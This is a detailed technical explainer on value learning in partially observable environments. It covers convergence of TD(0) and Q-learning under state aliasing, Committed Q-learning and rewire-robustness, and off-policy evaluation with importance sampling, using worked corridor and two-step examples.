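The gap can also vanish for every policy, in two different ways. One is when the environment always enters the aliased states in the same proportions. Each visit then does draw a fresh hidden state, so the averaged MDP is accurate. This would be true of Sutton's example if states 2 and 3 each led to 4a half the time.

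The two estimates can also agree by a coincidence of symmetry. Allen and colleagues built an environment called Parity Check, in which the learner sees two colors in turn and then chooses up or down at a junction. Up is right only if the two colors belong to the same family. Every observation has an expected return of zero, so Monte Carlo and TD(0) agree, even though a learner without memory can't do better than guess. Adding almost any random one-bit memory revealed a gap between the estimates. Allen and colleagues found such coincidences to be rare, so agreement is good evidence, though not proof, that the observations suffice.

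### The theorem of 1994

The equations so far identify where a table would stay if it got there. Singh and colleagues proved that it does get there, for TD(0) and for Q-learning. Their theorem for Q-learning has three main assumptions:

- The behavior policy never changes, and it gives every action a positive probability everywhere.
- Under that policy the hidden states form an ergodic chain, so the environment keeps returning to all of them and the long-run fractions don't depend on where it started.
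- The step sizes for each entry add up to infinity, their squares have a finite sum, and they never increase. A step size of one over the number of visits satisfies the first two conditions in the usual way.

The table then converges with probability one to the solution of the Q-learning equation above. The theorem has P(s | o, a) where that equation has P(s | o), but the two are equal when the behavior policy is memoryless. The result for TD(0) is the same except that the policy under evaluation gathers the data. Sinha and Mahajan note that the same kind of argument applies to Sarsa with a fixed policy.

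The noise makes the proof difficult. In an MDP, the random part of each update has a mean of zero given everything that happened before, so standard results about averages apply. With aliasing, that mean may not be zero. When the robot drives forward after coming up the ramp, it always reaches the bay, and the update exceeds the averaged MDP's prediction by 0.9 × (10 − 10/3) = 6. When it comes by elevator, the update falls short by 3. The route therefore determines the sign of the error. But the robot comes by elevator twice as often, so the errors cancel over the long run, though not at each visit: 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 3 = 0.

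The later proof by Sinha and colleagues makes the structure easy to see. Let Q̄ and V̄ be the predicted limits, and let the error be Q(o, a) − Q̄(o, a). Whenever the learner updates an entry,

new error = (1 − α) × old error + α × (U₀ + U₁ + U₂)

U₀ = r − r̄(o, a)

U₁ = γ[V̄(o′) − Σ P̄(x | o, a) V̄(x)], summing over possible next observations x

U₂ = γ[V(o′) − V̄(o′)]

where V(o′) is the largest current entry at the next observation. U₀ is the noise in the reward and U₁ is the noise in the transition, like the 6 and −3 above. The hidden state, the observation and the action together do form a Markov chain, even though the observations alone don't. Along that chain, the frequencies settle to their long-run values, under which both kinds of noise average to zero. Shrinking step sizes then make their accumulated effect disappear.

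The remaining term, U₂, is at most γ times the largest error in the table. The Bellman equation of the averaged MDP is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to any two tables reduces the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. When γ = 0.9 and the noise has become negligible, errors that are all below 10 eventually fall below about 9, then below about 8.1, and so on down to zero. The contraction also ensures that the equation has only one solution.

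Singh and colleagues reached the same result with a different argument. They first had the learner collect its changes over a batch of M steps before applying them. In a long enough batch, the share of visits to each hidden state is close to its occupancy weight, so the batch acts almost like one update in the averaged MDP. They then argued that applying the changes immediately makes no difference in the limit. This part of the argument requires nearly equal step sizes within a batch, so they added the condition that step sizes never increase.

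The 1994 theorem as printed allows any fixed policy that keeps trying every action, but Sinha and Mahajan describe the result as covering only actions chosen without regard to the observation. Their own version, which follows later work, covers behavior policies that depend on the agent state, which can be any finite summary of the past. It also drops the requirement that the step sizes never increase.

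### Entropy bonuses

Many practical learners receive a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. Sinha and colleagues extended the theorem in 2025 to Q-learning with bonuses of this kind. With the most common one, based on the entropy of the policy, the update replaces the maximum over next actions by a soft maximum:

(1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(o′, a′)), summing over actions a′

The limit solves the Q-learning equation with the soft maximum in place of max, and r̄ and P̄ don't change. When β is large, the soft maximum is almost the same as the ordinary maximum. The policy derived from the limit is random, which can be an advantage under aliasing.

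One test of the prediction used a problem with four hidden states, two observations and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The behavior policy chose one action 20% of the time at the first observation and 80% at the second. In 25 runs of 100,000 steps each, the table entries converged to the values the theorem predicts.

The test is less demanding than it looks. According to the published transition probabilities, one of the four hidden states can't be entered from any other, so the environment soon leaves it for good. After that, the first observation covers only one hidden state, while the second still covers two, with weights of about 0.66 and 0.34. The rewards are also small compared with the entropy bonus. All four entries in the equation's solution lie between 6.33 and 6.41, and the resulting policy chooses each action between 48% and 52% of the time. The experiment confirms the formula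 for the limit but provides little evidence about whether the limit is useful for choosing actions.

*Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves a newer theorem for agent states that the designer can adjust. An outer procedure tunes the rule that summarizes the past, while soft Q-learning runs in an inner loop. Each setting of the rule has its own averaged MDP and its own limit. The proof again depends on noise that averages to zero under the long-run distribution, and it must show this for every setting at once.

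### From tables to features

Large problems have too many observations to store a separate value for each in a table. With *linear function approximation*, the learner describes each observation by a list of numerical features and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them, V(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + … + θ_dφ_d(o). The learner updates the weights θ, so a reward at one observation changes the estimated values of others.

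Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, proved that TD(0) still converges in this setting. The long-run averages of the process that generates the data must exist, and the influence of the past must fade fast enough, but the process doesn't have to come from a POMDP. Kara uses the long-run distribution to build a "stationary regime MDP" from the expected cost (he uses costs instead of rewards) and the next-state probabilities, both given the current observation and action. For a POMDP with a table, this is the same as the averaged MDP.

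When the estimate is limited to functions that the features can express, TD(0) converges to the one estimate that stays the same after two steps. The first step applies the Bellman equation of the stationary regime MDP to the estimate, and the second replaces the result with the closest function that the features can express. The closest function has the smallest mean squared difference from the result, weighted by how often each observation occurs under the policy being evaluated. Weighting by that policy's visits makes the two steps together a contraction.

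Q-learning lacks that property because it maximizes over actions that the behavior policy may seldom take. Kara finds no general guarantee and lists three special cases in which Q-learning converges. In the first, the features represent the costs and transitions of the stationary regime MDP exactly. In the second, the greedy policy never relies on features that are rare in the data, a condition that becomes very restrictive as γ approaches 1. In the third, the values are stored in a table, possibly with nearby observations grouped into bins. The theorem about tables is therefore still the main guarantee available for Q-learning.

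Kara also bounds the error of TD(0). The distance between its estimate and the value function of the stationary regime MDP is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest distance the features allow. But that value function belongs to the fictitious process. In Sutton's example, with one feature per observation, the bound is zero, but TD(0) would still assign 0.9 to observations 2 and 3. Kara states that the bound doesn't determine how far the estimate is from the policy's real value, and gives a partial answer for POMDPs in which the learner remembers a few recent observations.

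### A limit can still give a bad policy

None of these theorems guarantees that choosing the action with the highest entry is a good idea. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, ran ordinary Q-learning on a problem with six hidden states, two observations and two actions. They used three fixed behavior policies and then calculated what the greedy policy from each limit would earn:

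| Probability of action 0 at the first observation | Probability of action 0 at the second observation | Discounted return of the greedy policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.064 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.633 |

The best deterministic memoryless policy earns 2.633, so one behavior policy led Q-learning to the best policy in that class, while another led it to a policy that earns nothing. All three behavior policies satisfied the theorem's conditions.

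There is a general bound on the loss. Sinha and Mahajan show that the greedy policy falls short of the best policy with unlimited memory by at most

2/(1 − γ) × [ε + γδρ]

ε measures how far r̄ can be from the expected reward given the full history, δ does the same for P̄ and the next agent state, and ρ measures how much the limiting values vary. If the agent state is nearly as good as a true state, ε and δ are small, and so is the bound. In the robot's corridor δ is large, because the full history determines whether the bay comes next, while the averaged MDP gives it a probability of 1/3. With γ = 0.9, the formula then multiplies the error by 20. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) makes a fair criticism of similar bounds for actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a value function together. Such bounds limit the lost return but don't locate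 the solutions or determine how much return each one loses.

The other large gap is that real learners change their policies as they learn. An ε-greedy learner, for example, usually takes the action with the highest entry but chooses at random a small fraction of the time. Each change of policy changes the occupancy weights, and therefore the averaged MDP that determines what the table converges to. Sinha and colleagues say that their proof covers neither ε-greedy Q-learning nor Sarsa, because it needs the long-run distribution of one fixed policy.

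The two-state loop shows why this matters. It has a single observation, so the table value for the next step is the same after either action, and the bootstrapped entries differ only in their mean immediate rewards. The rarer action always has the higher mean reward, but an ε-greedy policy takes the higher-valued action more often, so no table agrees with the policy it produces unless its two entries tie exactly. A policy that shifts gradually as the entries change can settle at equal probabilities, where both mean rewards are zero. Perkins and Pendrith proved in 2002 that consistent solutions of this kind exist when the policy varies continuously with the values, and they gave a counterexample for ε-greedy policies.

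## The entrance average and Committed Q-learning

A learner that looks one step ahead uses an observation's value to decide whether to go there. That decision should depend on the return from the hidden state in which the learner will arrive, but the true-value average is the expected return at a random moment spent in the observation. Eberhard and colleagues therefore value an observation by its *entrance average*, the mean value of the hidden states at which the environment enters the observation from outside, weighted by how often each is the entry point. They show when a bootstrapping rule converges to this average, and when acting on it gives the best memoryless policy.

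### A corridor with k positions

The main example is a corridor. A run begins at position 0, where a step to the left ends the run and a step to the right leads into positions 1 to k, which all look alike. Each step onto one of these positions gives a reward of −1. Stepping out at the far end gives a reward of k and ends the run. There is no discounting. The candidate values differ most clearly in the variant where stepping left from position 0 gives a reward of 1.

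A learner at position x that always goes right pays 1 for each of the k − x steps to the last position and then collects k, so

v(x) = k − (k − x) = x

From the start, going right gives a reward of −1 and leads to position 1, for a total of −1 + 1 = 0. Going left is therefore better for any corridor length.

The always-right policy visits each position once per run, so every position has a weight of 1/k. The average of the true values is (1 + 2 + … + k)/k = (k + 1)/2. A look-ahead from the start values a step to the right at −1 + (k + 1)/2, which is more than 1 when k is more than 3. With five positions, the corridor appears to be worth 3 and going right appears to be worth 2. The average includes positions near the exit, where the agent has already received most of the negative rewards, but the agent never enters the corridor there.

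In the averaged MDP, a step to the right stays in the corridor with probability (k − 1)/k and leaves it with probability 1/k. The bootstrapped value V solves

V = (k − 1)/k × (−1 + V) + 1/k × k

Multiplying by k gives kV = (k − 1)V − (k − 1) + k. The terms in V leave a single V on the left, and the right side comes to 1. So V = 1 for every k, which is exactly the value of position 1, and the look-ahead correctly values going right at 0. (Eberhard and colleagues print the reward on the left as 2, but the corridor lengths at which they find mistakes fit a reward of 1.)

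This is a limited case against the definition that Singh and colleagues proposed in 1994. The start isn't aliased, so a Monte Carlo table of action values records returns of 0 for going right from there and 1 for going left, and ranks them correctly. The mistake appears only when a learner uses the corridor's true-value average in a look-ahead. Bootstrapping and planning both do this, so a value meant for them has to rank actions correctly when used this way.

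### Errors that no amount of data can measure

Singh and colleagues' average minimizes the *value error*, the mean of [V(o) − v(s)]² over all visits. Another common objective is the *Bellman error*, the mean of

[V(o) − E(r + V(o′) | s)]²

which compares each value with the expected next reward plus the next value. In the corridor this does even worse. At every position but the last, the difference is V − (V − 1) = 1 whatever V is. The start's own value can adjust to make its term zero. Only the last position has any influence on V, and there the term is (V − k)². The minimum is at V = k, so a look-ahead goes wrong once k is more than 2.

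Both errors depend on the hidden state s, and Sutton and Barto had shown that this makes them impossible to estimate from what a learner observes. For example, suppose every run in one building starts in a hall, and a coin toss sends the robot to a red room or a blue room. Leaving the red room gives a reward of 1, and leaving the blue room gives 0. A second building has two halls that look identical. Half the runs start in the hall that always leads to the red room, and the rest start in the hall that always leads to the blue room. The two buildings produce the same logs. Values of 0.5 for the hall, 1 for red and 0 for blue have a value error of zero in the first building but 1/8 in the second, because the two halls there are worth 1 and 0.

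The best values by that measure are still the same in both buildings, but the values that minimize the Bellman error are different. In the first building they are 1 for red and 0 for blue. In the second they are 3/4 and 1/4, because moving the rooms' values closer together reduces the error in the two halls. They differ even though neither room is aliased and the robot could not tell from any log which building it is in.

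Eberhard and colleagues replace s by o inside the expectations and call the results the *value risk* and the *Bellman risk*. The Bellman risk is the mean of

[V(o) − E(r + V(o′) | o)]²

Two environments that generate the same data have the same risks, and a running average over the data can estimate those risks. Minimizing the value risk still gives the true-value average. Minimizing the Bellman risk gives the solution of the averaged MDP's equation, since that solution makes the risk zero. TD(0) reaches this solution, so its result exactly minimizes the Bellman risk even though it differs from the true-value average.

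### Why one entrance is enough

The corridor's bootstrapped value is correct because the learner always enters at position 1. Eberhard and colleagues call an environment *quasi-Markov* if every observation has a single entry distribution. Whenever the observation changes to o, the new hidden state is s with a fixed probability σ(s | o), whatever the previous state and action were. The same distribution applies when a run begins in o. The definition does not limit how much the past matters between entry and exit.

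Their *entrance value lemma* says that in such an environment, for any memoryless policy, the value in the averaged MDP is

V(o) = Σ σ(s | o) v(s), summing over hidden states s

The proof uses matrices, but counting steps gives the idea. Suppose a stay in o lasts N steps on average. Then one step in N leaves o, so the averaged MDP leaves with probability 1/N at each step, and its stays also last N steps on average. Its reward per step is the mean reward of a real stay divided by N, so the mean total reward per stay is also the same, as are the chances of moving to each other observation. In the corridor, N = k and the total reward per stay is −(k − 1) + k = 1. Some stays in the averaged MDP are far shorter than real ones and others far longer, even though the averages match.

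After an exit, the averaged MDP assigns the same value to every arrival at the next observation. This is valid if all arrivals follow the same entry distribution, which is the quasi-Markov condition. Sutton's six-state example violates this condition because states 2 and 3 lead to different states in the aliased pair.

The lemma also explains why the bootstrapped value of driving forward in the delivery robot's slippery corridor, 4.09, was close to the entrance average of 4.5 but not equal to it. The environment is quasi-Markov, but the lemma is about undiscounted totals. Without discounting, the equation becomes V = 1/4 × 10 + 1/2 × V, which gives 5, the mean of 10 and 0. If the discount of 0.9 were instead a 10% chance that the run ends at each step, stays in the south would be shorter, and the weights would change from 1/4 and 3/4 to 2/7 and 5/7, making the value exactly 4.5. The gap arises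 because the table discounts rewards but counts late visits in full. Eberhard and colleagues expect their analysis to carry over to discounted problems with minor changes.

Because runs also begin according to the entry distributions, every memoryless policy has the same expected return in the real environment and in the averaged MDP, so the same memoryless policies are best in both. This holds only if the averaged MDP uses, for each action, the weights that arise when the learner keeps taking that action from entry to exit. Ordinary Q-learning gets these weights wrong.

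### What fresh random actions do to the weights

Return to the original version of the corridor, in which ending the run on the left costs 1. Always going right earns 0 and is now the best policy. Take three positions, and suppose that stepping back from position 1 to the start also costs 1. An ordinary Q-learner tosses a coin at every step. It often turns around inside the corridor and seldom gets to the end, so the weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If going right is the better action in the corridor, its entry solves

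V = 5/6 × (−1 + V) + 1/6 × 3

which gives V = −2. (The entry for going left is −2.5, so right is indeed better.) At the start, going right then has a value of −3 and going left has −1. The greedy policy ends the run immediately and loses 1.

The environment is quasi-Markov, and the behavior policy tries every action. But only one in six of the learner's rightward steps in the corridor leaves it, whereas a learner that always went right would leave on one step in three. The table therefore undervalues the policy of always going right, because its values include the effect of detours that this policy would never make.

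*Committed Q-learning* removes the detours with one extra condition in the code. The learner has a finite menu of action rules. A rule may be a single action, or a probability distribution such as "left or right with equal probability". The table has an entry Q(o, ω) for each observation o and rule ω. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. On entering an observation, the learner draws a rule ω from the menu, with a fixed positive probability for every rule.
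2. It takes an action according to ω and receives a reward r and the next observation o′.
3. It updates Q(o, ω) as in ordinary Q-learning, with rules in place of actions and no discount.
4. If o′ is the same as o, it keeps the rule and goes back to step 2. If the observation has changed or a new run begins, it draws again.

Ordinary Q-learning would draw a new action at each position. With commitment, a learner that draws "right" at position 1 passes through all three positions once, so the weights for that rule are 1/3 each. Its entry satisfies V = 2/3 × (−1 + V) + 1/3 × 3, which gives V = 1. A learner that draws "left" goes straight back to the start, so all the weight for that rule is on position 1, and its entry is −1. At the start, going right is now worth 0, and the greedy policy is correct.

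The action has become evidence about the hidden state, as it was in the logs of the operator who knew which doors were locked. The dependence was harmful in those logs because the robot couldn't reproduce the operator's choices. The learner needs this dependence here, because a policy that always goes right in the corridor produces the same dependence when it runs on its own. Any policy that assigns one rule to each observation is already committed in this sense, so exploring that way loses nothing.

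Crook and Hayes proposed a similar idea in 2007, the "consistent exploration" of pairs of observations and actions, in *Consistent exploration improves convergence of reinforcement learning on POMDPs*. Their algorithm, CEQ(λ), did better than Sarsa(λ), the multi-step form of Sarsa, on randomly generated POMDPs. Eberhard and colleagues credit Benjamin Van Roy with a precedent for the choice of weights. In 2006, he analyzed averaging by the policy's own long-run visits and obtained a better bound on lost performance, but he proposed no concrete algorithm for finding the solution.

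### Several entrances

Many environments aren't quasi-Markov. Suppose the learner can recognize position k, so that only positions 1 to k − 1 look alike. It can then enter the shared observation at position 1, from the start, or at position k − 1, by stepping back from position k. The two entrances have very different values. But as long as ending the run on the left carries a penalty of 1, going right everywhere is best, and swapping the two entrances wouldn't change that.

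Eberhard and colleagues turn this into a general test. A *rewiring* of an environment changes only the hidden states at which observations are entered. It has to preserve three things:

- the probability that a run starts in each observation;
- the probability of each next observation, given the hidden state and the action;
- all transitions between hidden states that share an observation.

The new entry distributions must also be mixtures of the environment's existing ones. An environment is *rewire-robust* if every policy that is optimal in some rewiring is also optimal in the original, where "optimal" means best among memoryless policies that use the menu. Quasi-Markov environments are always rewire-robust because they have only one entry distribution per observation and so can't be rewired into anything else.

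The main theorem assumes that every memoryless policy eventually ends the run from any hidden state, that the fixed behavior policy gives every rule a positive probability, and that the step sizes have the form τ₁/(t + τ₂) with positive constants. Under these assumptions, the table converges with probability one in any environment with deterministic observations. The limit values are the optimal values of the rewiring in which every entrance to an observation follows the average entry distribution under the behavior policy. That rewiring is quasi-Markov, so by the lemma the greedy policy is optimal there. If the original environment is rewire-robust, the greedy policy is also optimal in it.

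So the proof shows that the table's values are right for a rewired environment, but not that they are right for the real one. Robustness ensures that the difference doesn't affect the best choice. The proof needs robustness only to the rewiring that the behavior policy produces, which is a weaker sufficient condition. When the greedy policy is unique, this condition is also necessary.

Without robustness, the behavior policy matters again. Return to the variant in which ending the run on the left pays 1, and let k = 10 with the last position recognizable. Left is still best from the start. Suppose the committed learner tosses a coin whenever its observation changes. Then a quarter of its entries into the shared observation are at position 9, after stepping back from position 10. The entrance average when going right is

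3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 9 = 3

so going right from the start appears to be worth 2, and the greedy policy earns 0 when it could earn 1. The corridor has the same layout in both versions, and only the reward on the left determines whether it is rewire-robust. An engineer with a floor plan could check this, but the learner doesn't see where it enters.

### The older condition: constant optimal values

Earlier guarantees of optimality required stronger assumptions. In 2018, Majeed and Hutter proved in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* that ordinary Q-learning finds the optimal action values if each action has the same optimal value after all histories that lead to the same observation. Rewards and transitions may still depend on the whole history.

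One of their examples has four hidden states, two observations and one available action. Two of the states share an observation but differ in reward and transitions. The first gives a reward of about 0.24 and leads to either observation with equal probability. The second gives no reward but always leads to the better observation. With γ = 0.9, these differences cancel, so both states are worth about 4.74. In their simulations, Q-learning reached the right values in this example and in a second one, whose transition probabilities kept changing with the learner's past success.

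The proof gives each history its own update, which on average pulls the table toward a target. In general, different histories have different targets. When the optimal values are constant, all the targets coincide, and every update shrinks the distance by the same factor γ. The limit then doesn't depend on how often each history occurs, so the behavior policy doesn't affect it as long as the policy keeps trying every action at every observation. Q-learning thus regains the independence from the behavior policy that it otherwise loses under aliasing.

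Majeed and Hutter call their condition necessary and sufficient. It is necessary in the sense that one table entry can't store two different optimal values. But the 1994 theorem shows that it isn't necessary for convergence, and it isn't necessary for finding the best policy either. In the corridor, the optimal value of going right ranges from 1 to k, and Committed Q-learning still finds the best policy.

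Eberhard and colleagues prove that constant optimal values imply a stronger form of rewire-robustness, in which an observation may be entered at any of its hidden states, including ones that the environment never uses as entrances. If all the states are worth the same, the place of entry can't matter. The converse is false, since the corridor has the stronger property without constant values. Rewire-robustness doesn't require this stronger property either. In another of their examples, three states look alike and the learner can enter at only two of them. Swapping those two entrances doesn't change the best route, but opening an entrance at the third state would create a better route.

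### The experiment and the limits of the method

Eberhard and colleagues ran both algorithms in corridors of several lengths, with 1,000 random seeds. Committed Q-learning quickly found the optimal policy, while ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors. Both learners were ε-greedy, with the share of random choices falling from 10% to 1% over the first 1,000 steps. The theorem assumes a fixed behavior policy, so the experiment suggests the method also works in a setting the proof doesn't cover. However, the experiment used only one environment, which was built to show the difference between the algorithms.

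The theory also requires deterministic observations, meaning that each hidden state always produces the same one. If a camera detects a sign in the corridor only half the time, the observation can change while the robot stays in the same place. The robot would then draw a new rule at each change, so it would not stay committed to one rule where commitment is needed.

Eberhard and colleagues also don't know how large the set of rules has to be when the best policy is random, or what happens when an environment is only approximately rewire-robust. Some assumption about the environment is probably unavoidable. They cite Michael Littman's 1994 result that finding the best memoryless policy under this kind of aliasing is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

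Some environments have no useful value for the aliased observation. In the paper's example, a learner at a can go right to c or up to b. From b it can go right to d, or up, which ends the run with a reward of 0. c and d look alike, but c leads to a gain and d to a loss, say 1 and −1. The best policy goes right at a and would go up at b. A look-ahead chooses "right" at a only if the shared value of c and d is greater than b's value of 0, but it chooses "up" at b only if that shared value is less than 0.

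If the behavior policy goes up with probability δ, then c accounts for 1/(1 + δ) of the entries and d for δ/(1 + δ). The shared value is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is positive for every δ below 1, so the greedy policy goes right at b and loses 1. At a, the two actions tie, so the table gives the best route and the worst the same value. Under the same behavior policy, Monte Carlo estimation gives 1 for going right at a and −(1 − δ) for going up. At b, it gives −1 for going right and 0 for going up. The greedy policy for these estimates is correct in both places because Monte Carlo estimation never uses the shared value.

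## Why on-policy and off-policy learners disagree

Two learners that use the same rule to evaluate the same policy in the same environment can still get different answers if different behavior policies gathered their data. More data doesn't help, because the values each learner converges to depend on its behavior policy. In a fully observed problem, tabular Q-learning converges to the same values under every behavior policy that keeps trying every action. Pendrith and McGarity found a partially observed example with only two decisions in which the values depend on the behavior policy.

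### A forgotten choice

Each run has two steps. At the first step, the learner chooses action 0 or action 1 and gets no reward. At the second step, it sees the same observation whatever it chose before, and it chooses 0 or 1 again. The run then ends with a reward that depends on both choices:

| | Then action 0 | Then action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 first | 1 | −2 |
| Action 1 first | 0 | 2 |

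The hidden state at the second step is the learner's earlier choice, which a memoryless learner does not store. The best policy is to choose action 1 twice, which gives an undiscounted return of 2.

Suppose the behavior policy starts with action 1 with probability p and makes its second choice without regard to the first. The two entries at the second step then approach

Q(second step, 0) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

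Q(second step, 1) = (1 − p) × (−2) + p × 2 = 4p − 2

| p | Entry for 0 | Entry for 1 | Better-looking action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1 |

The action that looks better changes at p = 0.6 only because the occupancy weights change. Bootstrapping doesn't cause this, since the run ends after the second action and there is no later estimate to use. Monte Carlo estimation, Sarsa and Q-learning therefore all approach these same two numbers.

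If the learner could observe its earlier choice, the table would have four entries for the second step, and they would approach 1, −2, 0 and 2 whether p was 0.01 or 0.99. Q-learning would then assign a value of 1 to starting with action 0 and a value of 2 to starting with action 1, and would find the best policy.

### The best policy doesn't sustain itself

Bootstrapping causes a separate problem at the first step. A one-step rule gives both actions the same value whatever p is, as with observations 2 and 3 in Sutton's six-state example, so the values in the table don't favor starting with action 1.

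Suppose a Q-learner starts with the best policy and acts on its own estimates. At first, most of its data come from runs that start with action 1, so action 1 looks better at the second step. But the two action values at the first step are equal, and Pendrith and McGarity argue that the learner will end up choosing those actions about equally often. At that point (p = 0.5), the values at the second step are 0.5 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, so the learner switches to action 0 there. It ends up fluctuating between 0 then 0, which gives a reward of 1, and 1 then 0, which gives a reward of 0.

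Pendrith and McGarity call a policy a *learning equilibrium* if it stays the same when every table entry is replaced with the value that the learning method would reach under that policy. They proved that one-step Q-learning may have no learning equilibrium among the best memoryless policies. This settled a conjecture that Singh and colleagues made in a 1994 footnote, that Q-learning would not in general find the best deterministic memoryless policy.

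Adding a reward of 0.1 for starting with action 0 makes the argument independent of how the learner breaks ties. The entry for starting with 0 is now higher by exactly 0.1 under every behavior policy, so a learner that acts on its estimates usually starts with 0. Action 0 then looks better at the second step too, and the learner settles on 0 then 0, for a total reward of 1.1, while the best policy's total is still 2.

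Using a few more steps of real reward before bootstrapping doesn't remove the problem. If the rule uses n steps, n − 1 extra observations between the two choices are enough to restore it. For TD(λ), Pendrith and McGarity use a different example, in which runs begin at either of two places with equal probability. From one place, the learner can end the run at once for a known reward or continue to a shared observation, where it will receive 1. Runs from the other place also pass through the shared observation but receive 0. Continuing from the first place is really worth 1. With no discounting, TD(λ) values it at

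λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × V(shared)

where V(shared) is always below 0.5. At λ = 0 the estimate is below 0.5, so ending the run for 0.5 looks better. At λ = 0.9 the estimate is below 0.95, so it still looks better to accept 0.95, but the mistake costs much less.

Monte Carlo estimation with no discounting keeps the best policy stable. If the learner changes its action at one observation, its expected return changes by the probability of reaching that observation times the change in the first-visit value there. So any single change that looks better is better, and the best policy has no such change. But in the two-step example, the policy 0 then 0 is also stable, because changing only the first action lowers the reward from 1 to 0 and changing only the second lowers it to −2.

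### Evaluating one policy with another's data

The same example shows what goes wrong in off-policy evaluation. Suppose the target policy is "1 then 1". In its own data, every run has a return of 2, so its estimated return is 2. If the behavior policy instead chooses at random at both steps, each of the four runs makes up a quarter of the data. The entry for action 1 at the second step is then the average of −2 and 2, which is 0. A bootstrapping rule passes that 0 back to the first step, so it estimates the target policy's return as 0.

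Importance sampling can correct this, but only if it includes the right actions. For each action in the data, the ratio is

ρ = π(a | o) / b(a | o)

where π is the target policy and b is the behavior policy. Here the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for every action 1 and 0 for every action 0.

| Run | Reward | Ratio for the second action | Ratio for the first action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
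| 0 then 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 then 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 then 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Weighting each reward by the ratio for the second action alone gives (−4 + 4)/4 = 0, the same error as before. This ratio removes the runs that end with the wrong action, but half of the remaining runs began with an action the target policy never takes. Weighting by the product of both ratios gives 8/4 = 2, the correct answer.

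The probability of a run is the product of the environment's probabilities and the behavior policy's. Multiplying it by the ratios π/b replaces each b with π and leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. The learner can therefore correct the hidden states' weights without knowing the hidden states or how they change, provided that the behavior policy also chose actions from observations alone and its probabilities are known.

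At step t of a run, the ratios have three different jobs:

- The ratios for earlier actions convert the behavior policy's occupancy weights into the target policy's.
- The ratio for the current action is needed for a value of the observation as a whole, but not for the entry of one particular action.
- The ratios for later actions correct a Monte Carlo return. A bootstrapping rule can do without them if it averages the entries at the next observation with the target policy's probabilities.

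In an MDP with a table, the learner can leave out the earlier ratios because they affect only how often it updates each entry. With aliasing, leaving them out changes the values the learner converges to. Lecture slides for chapter 11 of Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Off-policy methods with approximation*, similarly distinguish an off-policy problem about the future from one about the present. The future problem, which the slides call the easy one, concerns the actions the target policy would take later. The present problem is that the data come from the wrong mix of situations.

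The two-step example has both problems. The start isn't aliased, so Monte Carlo estimation can correctly value starting with 1 from the random data. It weights each return by the ratio for the second action, which gives (0 × 0 + 2 × 2)/2 = 2. At the second step there are no later actions to correct for, and the error comes entirely from the past.

In *Off-Policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta built the full correction into TD(λ). Their method multiplies each update by the ratios since the start of the run, so that on average the updates follow the target policy's visits. They proved that it converges to a close approximation of the target policy's action values if runs have bounded length and the behavior policy gives every action some minimum probability. Their lower-variance variants also converge, but with some additional bias.

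### What the averaged process preserves

When a policy gathers its own data, the averaged MDP with these corrected weights has the same expected undiscounted return from the start of a run as the real environment, even if many of its other values are wrong. *Abstract Reward Processes* (Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any way of grouping the hidden states.

The averaged process gives the correct expected return from the start of a run. It starts runs in the same observations as the real process and takes its transition probabilities from the real transition counts, so it visits each observation the same number of times on average. The mean reward per visit is also the same, and the expected return is the sum over observations of average visits times mean reward. Values in the middle of a run can still be wrong. In Sutton's six-state example, TD(0) was right about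 the start and wrong about observations 2 and 3.

With off-policy data, Chaudhari and colleagues weight every observed transition and reward by the product of all the ratios up to that step. The estimated process then converges to the target policy's averaged process, so its return converges to the target policy's return. In the two-step example, this weighting changes the estimated reward at the second step from 0 to 2.

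### The price of reweighting the past

Weighting whole runs this way can give an estimate with very high variance. Suppose a run has 20 choices between two actions, the behavior policy tosses a coin each time, and the target policy is deterministic. Only one run in 2²⁰, about a million, matches the target policy throughout. That run gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero. The estimate is correct on average but useless with a thousand runs. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) says that this variance grows exponentially with the length of the run, unless the two policies choose very similar actions.

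In a fully observed problem, the learner can weight each state by how often the target policy visits it divided by how often the behavior policy does, instead of multiplying action ratios. This can keep the weights much smaller. If 18 irrelevant choices come before the two-step example, the product of action ratios can reach a million, but the hidden state at the last step still depends on only one earlier choice. That state's visit ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 if the choice was 1, and 0 otherwise.

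A learner that sees only observations can't use this shortcut directly. Both policies reach the last observation once per run, so the ratio of their visits to it is 1 and corrects nothing. The learner could treat the full history of observations and actions as its state, which makes the problem Markov again. But as Zhang and Jiang point out, the visit ratio for a history is the product of its action ratios, so the ratio is again a million.

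Zhang and Jiang study a method that Uehara and colleagues proposed in 2022 to avoid this problem. It estimates a function of future observations and actions whose average from each hidden state equals that state's value under the target policy. The error then depends on visit ratios for hidden states, but the function can take exponentially large values. They show that the error no longer grows exponentially if the behavior policy's data cover the target policy well enough, both in what the past reveals about the hidden state and in what can happen afterward. Their main results are for memoryless target policies. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) proves that evaluating target policies with memory is hard for every model-free method, so a tractable method would have to learn a model of the environment.

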